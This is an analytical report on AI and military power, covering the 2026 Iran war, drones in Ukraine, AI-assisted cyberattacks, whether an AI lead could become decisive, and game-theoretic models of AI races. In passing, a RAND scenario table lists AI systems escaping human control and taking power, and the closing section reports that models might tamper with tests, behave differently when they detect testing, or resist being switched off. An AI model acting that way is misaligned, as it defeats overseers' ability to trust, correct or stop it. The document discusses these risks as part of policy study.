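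The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested AI-assisted military planning on a very large scale. American forces used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons for each attack. They struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, now a Palantir product, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

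On the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, by comparison, American-led forces attacked about 150 targets. AI explains only part of the increase. Most bombs in 1991 were unguided, so a single target often needed several aircraft, whereas one modern aircraft can hit several targets. Planners had also prepared many of the Iranian targets before the war. Still, choosing and assigning targets appears to limit the pace of an air campaign less than it did in 1991.

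One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

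The competing explanations for Minab are compatible. If a database still lists a school as a military building, a program that ranks targets from the database will repeat the mistake, and a hurried officer may not check it. But the same thing can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence staff had placed a different building at the embassy's address. The distinctive danger of AI is that it increases the number of targets. If 1 percent of targets are wrong, a campaign against 1,000 targets hits 10 wrong ones, and a campaign against 13,000 hits 130. Planners would have to cut the error rate by more than nine tenths to keep the number of mistakes the same.

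Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI's help. Destroying targets faster is of limited use if losing them doesn't make the enemy give in. Scharre (2026), who studies military technology, concludes from the same war that cheap drones and AI let weaker opponents strike American forces well behind the front. He thinks the United States will not have the lead in these technologies that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

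### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides have used AI mainly to make cheap weapons more accurate. A pilot steers a small explosive drone by radio and often loses control of it in the last few hundred metres, when the enemy jams the signal. Software that recognises the target and steers the drone without a signal solves much of this problem. Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

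At a hit rate of 15 percent, a $500 drone costs about $3,300 for each hit. If software and a camera add $100 and raise the rate to 75 percent, each hit costs $800. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* recommends that American commanders judge weapons this way, by cost per effect. It also warns that opponents who adapt and manufacture faster could wear down an initial American advantage during a long campaign.

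Neither Russia nor Ukraine has turned drones into a lasting advantage, because each has copied the other's methods. When jamming became common, both started to fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed. The war in Ukraine fits Horowitz's prediction about cheap technology with commercial origins. It also supports the idea that adapting quickly is itself a source of strength, since a drone that worked in spring may be useless by autumn.

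The war in Ukraine is a limited guide to other wars. RAND researchers who studied its lessons for the United States call it a single data point and note that armies there have delivered mass mainly through artillery. The front in Ukraine is also close to the factories and workshops that supply it, whereas American forces in a war over Taiwan would have to bring their drones across an ocean.

Other countries learn from Ukraine too. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that military AI is tested in smaller wars and spreads from them, and point to knowledge exchanges among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Criminals may also be learning. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel-linked operatives have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training. Kempkey and colleagues add that human skill,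 not AI, has spread to such groups so far.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

AI should improve faster at hacking than at most kinds of fighting, because a model can practise on a computer and find out at once whether an attack worked, whereas a drone has to be flown to test it. Lohn (2025) makes this point in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, and collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with human hackers in a RAND study and concluded, as their title states, that *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

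Attacks with AI agents rose sharply in autumn 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. That is at least eight times the daily rate in spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has counted how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

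A rise in computer break-ins is weak evidence of a change in military strength. A criminal can attack thousands of companies and profit from the few that are careless, whereas an air force that wants to blind a particular radar station has to get into that system and act at a chosen hour. The American think tank CNAS (2025) observes that having to plan and coordinate cyber operations far in advance can make them hard to use for strategic aims, and that sufficiently capable AI could remove this obstacle. If so, states with the best models would gain a weapon they could use at short notice, while cheap models would mostly add to the number of ordinary attackers.

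### Offence, defence and scale

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. It affects both who wins and how safe states feel, since even equally strong states feel less safe when attack is easy. Researchers often ask whether a given technology favours attackers or defenders. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) treats this as one of the most important open questions about military AI.

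Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later, even if the technology stays the same. Suppose a country has a 100-kilometre border and each army unit can guard one kilometre. If each side has 20 units, most of the border is open and an attacker can walk through a gap. If each side has 100 units, the defender can guard the whole border, so every attack meets resistance.

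Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p. If the defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − fp))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds if the defender fixes every flaw it finds | Attacker succeeds if the defender fixes 80 percent |
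|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better AI on both sides makes attacks easier until each side finds half of the flaws, and harder after that. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* similarly forecasts opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term. But if defenders leave a fifth of the known flaws unfixed, even nearly perfect detection hardly helps them. The British agency's findings suggest that this second case is more realistic for now. The agency said the autumn attacks weren't new in kind and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

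On land, drones might shift the advantage between attack and defence more than once. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026), a CSIS report, argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons favour defence because they have made it deadly to gather troops for an attack. It also argues that swarms could give attackers the advantage again if commanders have a clear plan for using them. But defenders can buy swarms too, and might eventually have enough to cover a whole front.

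Past performance is a poor guide to which side a larger number of AI weapons will favour. Rivals may not even agree on who is stronger now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellite photographs can show a row of bombers, but not how well their software works.

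## Whether a lead in AI can become decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. American AI companies lead Chinese ones by months, which would not normally give the United States anything close to such an advantage. It might if AI systems took over AI research and made it much faster, because years' worth of progress could then happen in a few months.

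According to Rhodium Group, the American dispute over chip controls centres on whether a lead in AI could become decisive. Anthropic and its allies argue that the leader could soon pull far ahead, so Washington should tighten controls now. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others regard self-improving AI as another step in normal development. Both companies have a commercial interest in their position, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

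### How AI could speed up its own progress

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research with less and less human work. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and AI systems do all its research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last one if it requires less than twice as much research, and more time if it requires more than twice as much.

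| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

Progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's effectiveness. Doubling the effort makes the software about 3.3 times as effective in the top row, but only about 1.5 times as effective in the bottom row.

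In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives the same condition from the kind of growth model that economists apply to research by AI. Progress accelerates if adding AI researchers, even though they may duplicate each other's work, more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a feedback loop in which AI improves only its software from wider loops in which it also improves chip technology and, eventually, the whole process of making chips. They expect the software loop to concentrate power in one country or company, and the widest loop to spread it over many countries and industries. The widest loop might favour China more, because China has more electricity and installs more industrial robots than the United States.

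Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled the software loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They think there is about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would pack more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would pack in more than ten. The result depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how much further research improves software, how far software is from its limits, and how much it helps to add AI researchers in parallel. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

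### Why progress might not accelerate

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process can't go faster than its slowest essential step, and that physical limits eventually end rapid growth. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in ability. Rendall and colleagues, who themselves warn of an AI race, count the paper among what may be the strongest arguments against an explosion.

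Computer chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. The economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density had doubled about 21 times in between, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the last. A self-improving AI would gain 100 percent more researchers with each doubling of its efficiency, so progress would accelerate if software behaved like chips. Across the American economy as a whole, though, Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity fell much more for the same amount of improvement. Nobody knows whether AI software will resemble chips or the wider economy.

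Whether gains in AI look modest depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Ord observes that chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, which looks like slow, linear progress. But because Elo is a logarithmic scale, each extra 100 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds.

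Slow steps are a more serious obstacle. AI researchers can't use a better model until someone has trained and tested it. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. Suppose the first generation takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3). Progress would become infinitely fast after 48 months. Ord thinks generation times very probably can't keep shrinking towards zero. AI can rewrite the program around a model in seconds, but designing better training takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced lithography machines could take decades. If no generation could take less than three months, progress would settle at four generations a year.

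Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up for a while, continue at a fast but steady rate and then level off. It could level off well short of perfect intelligence, for example because developers lacked data on some skills. Even without an explosion, AI could change the balance of power. If it made research ten times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as five years did before.

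### What a six-month lead is worth

If two developers follow the same path six months apart, the leader's capability is 2^(6/d) times the follower's, where d is the number of months capability takes to double. The leader is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every twelve months, 4 times if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

These ratios are best understood as comparisons of how much research each side's AI can do. Military strength would probably differ much less, because 64 times as many weapons designers don't produce 64 times as many weapons.

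The gap may also be temporary. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month for four months and then reaches a limit, leaving it about 16 times ahead. Two months later the follower begins the same growth, and four months after that the two are level. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to do something while it is ahead that the follower couldn't undo.

A country that trails in AI may also progress more slowly than the leader. When AI does the research, the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on how many chips it has. American compute is already about six times what Chinese companies can use, so China would probably fall further behind if both countries automated their research. A six-month lead could then grow to a year or more, even if Chinese developers had equally good ideas.

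There are signs that AI progress is already speeding up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead has models that can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's can, up from 1.8 times. Ord cautions that the measure could become infinite without AI matching people in general, because a model would only have to never fail at this kind of task.

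### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic has published several measures of how far Claude has taken over the company's own research and engineering.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Over 80 percent in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Overstates the gain in useful work |
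| Estimates by 130 research staff of their own output with AI | 4 times as much (median) | People often overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 52 times faster in April 2026, from 3 times in May 2025 | The goal was fixed, and the original code left much room for improvement |
| Choosing the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a detour | Claude chose better 64 percent of the time | Where the researcher had chosen well, Claude did better only about 20 percent of the time |

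The speed test shows the largest improvement. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast. But such results don't yet make Claude a self-sufficient AI researcher. As the last row shows, it is strongest when someone has set a goal that a computer can check, and weaker at deciding what is worth trying.

In April 2026, Anthropic tested a group of Claude agents on a longer piece of research, asking them to study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result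 also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Claude's share has grown since then. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing a securities filing, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A jump from 8 to 45 times within a few months reflects the volume of code more than the pace of research. A September post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development gives a more useful figure. Using ratings by its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February.

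If Claude had simply taken over a quarter of the work people used to do, Anthropic could do about a third more work. The true gain may be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because Claude does some projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth the time.

In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). For Anthropic's model Claude to do this, its judgement would have to catch up with its skill at carrying out experiments. Anthropic argues that research would speed up considerably even if that didn't happen, because most progress comes from small improvements rather than brilliant ideas.

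### What could shrink a lead

A trained model is a file, so a spy who copies it can immediately end the leader's advantage in that model. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might be content to let the Americans develop artificial general intelligence first, because it could steal the results and expect to put them to better use.

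Stealing models helps a rival less when progress is fast. If capability doubles every month and the thief needs three months to steal a model and get it running, the leader's newest model will be eight times as capable as the stolen one by then. To keep up, the thief would need continuous access, which is harder to hide than a single break-in. It would also need enough chips to run what it stole.

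Competitors also shrink a lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the leading model's answers. A company could withhold those answers by keeping its best model for its own research. It might accept the lost sales if it expected the model to build a much better one within months.

The leader's own research can also slow down. Anthropic reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck. AI could do more of the reviewing, but mistakes might then go unnoticed. Experiments are harder to speed up because they need the same chips as the AI systems doing the research. They limit a project's pace however fast AI thinks and codes. These limits affect both sides, but the leader reaches them first, which gives the follower time to catch up.

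Deployment can take longer than research. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that a brilliant design for a weapon still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions that people disagree about. Suppose the leader's AI designs a new missile interceptor that takes two years to build, and a rival whose AI is six months behind gets a similar design six months later. If both build at the same speed, the leader will have its interceptors only six months before the rival, although the leader's AI may be 64 times as capable in the meantime. Cyberattacks are an exception because they need no factory, so a sudden lead in AI would probably affect computer networks first.

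### A lead against a nuclear-armed rival

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. Invading such a state is therefore extremely dangerous as long as some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers so that some will survive.

Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could remove the protection that nuclear weapons provide. An attacker might use it to find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers and destroy them all at once, or to build a missile shield that lets nothing through. The idea has some basis in existing technology. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

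Fearon thinks neither method would work against a rival that took sensible precautions. A disarming attack would need thousands of steps to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse it realistically. If the rival has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy all of them only 37 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent, at least one weapon would survive about one time in ten. The same faults might affect many weapons at once, which would change these odds, but the attacker couldn't find out by how much without starting a war.

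Even without advanced AI, the rival could also make its weapons harder to find by building decoys, moving launchers at random and keeping bombers in the air. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't reach them. To protect its command systems from hacking, the rival could cut them off from outside networks and give its crews random codes printed on paper.

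A missile shield has a similar problem. If it stops 99 percent of 600 warheads, six get through. The rival can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid the shield. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. These countermeasures aren't all cheap, but the rival needs only one of them to work.

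Some of Fearon's arguments are weaker. He relies partly on the claim that no computer could combine so much sensor data well enough for a disarming strike, but approximate methods might be good enough. The decoys and the lack of testing are better reasons to doubt that such a strike would work. Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he remarks that nuclear deterrence might not be among the five biggest problems in that case.

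An imperfect first strike combined with an imperfect missile shield would be more worrying than either alone. If the strike destroyed 90 percent of a rival's 600 warheads and the shield stopped 95 percent of the rest, three would get through. Few leaders would accept the loss of three cities, but a leader who already expected nuclear war might. The rival may not have time to build new submarines, which takes years, but it can disperse launchers and put bombers in the air much sooner. The attacker would also need years to build its sensors and interceptors, which would give the rival more time to respond.

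On balance, Fearon's case is persuasive, and a lead in AI is unlikely to let one major nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. That would still be true if the United States were much richer and better armed. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army can win if it cares more about the outcome.

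Nuclear weapons give much less protection against smaller losses. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. A nuclear state could also lose export markets and allies to a rival with better AI, and threatening nuclear war over them would hardly be credible. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and a large AI lead could be decisive against them unless a nuclear ally was willing to defend them.

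### One leader or several

The effects of a lead also depend on how many others can build similar systems. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible futures after the development of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The report draws on existing research and 26 interviews with specialists, and its scenarios were chosen for possible impact rather than likelihood.

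| Outcome | Several developers in a close race | One developer far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Democracies share the technology and keep it from their adversaries | American companies and their government lead by more than a year |
| Its adversaries gain | China draws level, and a new cold war follows | China leads, and AI strengthens authoritarian rule |
| Neither gains | Cheap AI spreads to companies, criminals and other groups | AI systems escape human control and take power |
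| Development stops or slows | An accident leads to a treaty, which both sides evade | China uses force because it fears falling behind permanently |

If several developers have advanced AI, the distribution of power depends heavily on its cost. In the cold war scenario, advanced AI is so expensive that only the United States and China can stay at the frontier. If it becomes cheap, or if theft or open releases spread the best models, both governments lose power to smaller groups. Controls on chip exports could slow this spread, but only if training and running the models still takes large numbers of advanced chips.

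If one developer is far ahead, the outcome depends more on who that developer is and whether it can control its own systems. The scenario in which the United States leads turns out well only because Pavel and colleagues assume that the government works closely with the companies, prevents theft and manages the social disruption. They also assume that AI favours attackers, which gives the government a reason to take direct control. In their scenario where several democracies lead together, AI favours neither attack nor defence, so it is safer to let many people use it.

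The scenarios are useful for finding the assumptions behind a policy. American chip controls, for instance, rest on the belief that being first matters. Pavel and colleagues consider this uncertain, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits, although a follower without enough compute might never catch up. The scenarios can't show that centralisation causes a particular outcome, because Pavel and colleagues built the grid so that each result appears in both columns.

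In December 2026, the world is closer to having several leading AI developers than a single dominant one. Three American companies compete for the best model, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. A software explosion of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe could make one developer dominant within a year or so, which would leave governments little time to decide who should control the leading system.

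## How a race can lower safety

If a lead in AI might become decisive, every developer has a reason to hurry. Safety work takes time because developers have to test a model for unwanted behavior and fix the problems they find. A developer that skips some of this work finishes sooner but is more likely to release a model it can't control.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

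For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a less capable team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities differ so much that cutting corners on safety seldom changes who wins.

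Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains xse/µ. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by x/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they choose complete safety.

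Hostility between teams raises the danger because teams will risk more to stop a rival they hate. Adding teams also raises the danger, because each team is less likely to win and so suffers less from its own carelessness. In the table, each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
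|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak gives up more safety because it can't win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the runner-up is. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just below 0.2. It would take that risk because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to 0.3, where the runner-up can't win even with no precautions, and this leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster.

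This result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck to the model and finds that when small leads matter less, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. AI research involves plenty of luck, so this version is probably more realistic. The paper also considers disasters caused by the losers' AI, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Including these disasters makes the race more dangerous, since losers tend to be weak teams that skimp on safety, and each team can leave the safety work to others.

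### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team competes. But states might choose not to race, depending largely on how bad they think a disaster would be.

Suppose states A and B can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 10 and losing 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if both hold back, each gets 5. If either state races, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster for both. If a disaster is worth −5 to each state, a state that races alone expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7, and its rival expects −1. The table gives A's payoff first.

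| Disaster costs 5 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| A races | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 3, although each would get 5 if both held back. The payoffs change if a disaster takes 20 from each state instead.

| Disaster costs 20 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
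| A holds back | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, because racing alone would give it a payoff of only 4. But if B races, A still prefers to race. This is a trust dilemma, in which neither state wants to start a race but each will race if the other does. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the loss from a disaster exceeds 15.

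*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The main argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, losing control of it would be catastrophic for the state that built it, because the system could defeat that state's armed forces too. Loss of control would also be more likely, because only very fast progress could put one state so far ahead, and methods for controlling AI might not keep up. The paper adds that whoever controlled such a system could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so even a successful American project could end American democracy.

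Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't establish how much trust states need. In the second table, A should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that B will. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With those payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11 percent sure that the other will hold back. They conclude that even far-from-perfect checks on compliance could prevent a race, but this depends on how much states benefit from mutual restraint, which nobody has measured.

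The two states may also disagree about the danger, and a race can start even if only one of them thinks the danger is small. If B puts the harm from a disaster at 5 and A puts it at 20, B races whatever A does, so A races too.

A state may race even when it expects to lose by doing so. If a disaster means a loss of 50, each state expects a payoff of −6 if both race, but −10 if it holds back while its rival races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this situation the "suicide region" and predicts that voluntary pauses won't work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a trust dilemma, however, a pause can work without changing the payoffs, but it has to convince each state that the other will stop.

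### When self-interested states would stop

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) supports the more pessimistic view. It models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between normal and accelerated development. In the model, countries are likely to accelerate if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model can't show whether states would give up the technology altogether, because it assumes that exactly one country will develop it.

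Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more optimistic. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause, and a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- Capability gap: how far one state is ahead.
- Winner's advantage (W): 1 if the winner takes everything, and 0 if the loser benefits equally.
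- Cost of disaster (C): how bad losing control would be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- Uncertainty (σ): how much luck affects who wins.

The two states behave in one of four ways. If C is low, both race. If it is high enough, both pause. Between these levels there can be a trust dilemma, or a leader that pauses while its weaker rival races to overtake it. For equal states, the formula for the value of C at which mutual pausing becomes stable is:

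C = (W / 2r) × (1 − e<sup>−r/σ</sup>) − 1

Here r is the risk of disaster, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not hostility. The benefit of breaking a pause rises with W and falls with σ, since a head start is worth less when luck matters more. Their formulas give these thresholds:

| Case | C needed for a mutual pause to be stable | C needed for a state to pause while its rival races |
|---|---|---|
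| Equal states, winner takes everything, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first case, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first case, but one state has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice | 3.6 | 1.4 for the leader, 16.4 for the follower |

In the first case, a government that thought losing control was twice as bad as a safe win was good would pause if it trusted its rival to do the same. A government that feared human extinction might well put C above 8.9 and pause whatever its rival did. But the thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling σ halves the first threshold, while lowering the risk of disaster from 15 to 5 percent raises it from 1.6 to 2.9.

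The last row is the most relevant to the United States and China. A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but makes the follower less willing. If American chip controls widen the gap, they could make the United States more willing to slow down and China less willing.

Roussel and colleagues make two assumptions that favour pausing. The first is that a pause removes all the risk, which no known safety method can do. The second is that when both states pause, one of them still wins by building superintelligence safely. Their model therefore supports slower, more careful development better than it supports a ban, under which neither state would win.

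Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control over AI as more damaging. They point to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and to the AI safety institutes that followed. They also cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll is good evidence of public concern, but their main examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made AI dominance its goal.

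In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) analyses a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry worse.

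Repeated play makes things worse, which is surprising because it often helps players cooperate by letting each punish the other later for cheating. But the threat of punishment is weaker if the winner of a race could become too strong to punish. In Root's series, conditions for cooperation emerge only after he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. If each year of racing carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, the total risk would reach about 40 percent after ten years. A government that looked only one year ahead might accept a risk that it would reject over a decade.

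### The dangers of racing and the case for it

Rendall and colleagues think an American race for superintelligence would create three dangers: China might win, the rivalry could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI altogether.

An American campaign to develop AI first may raise the risk of losing if China isn't yet trying hard, because it could provoke China into racing. Suppose the United States has a 90 percent chance of being first if China continues at its current pace, and 70 percent if China races. Provoking China would then triple the risk of losing, from 10 to 30 percent, unless the campaign sped up American progress enough to compensate.

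Losing control of AI could be worse than losing the race or a war breaking out, because it could permanently harm every country. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour they want, but they can't be sure why a system behaves that way. A model rewarded for making a program pass its tests might learn to write better code or to tamper with the tests. Rendall and colleagues point out that advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so good test results may not predict what a model does afterwards. A system far more capable than people might also resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve its goals once off.

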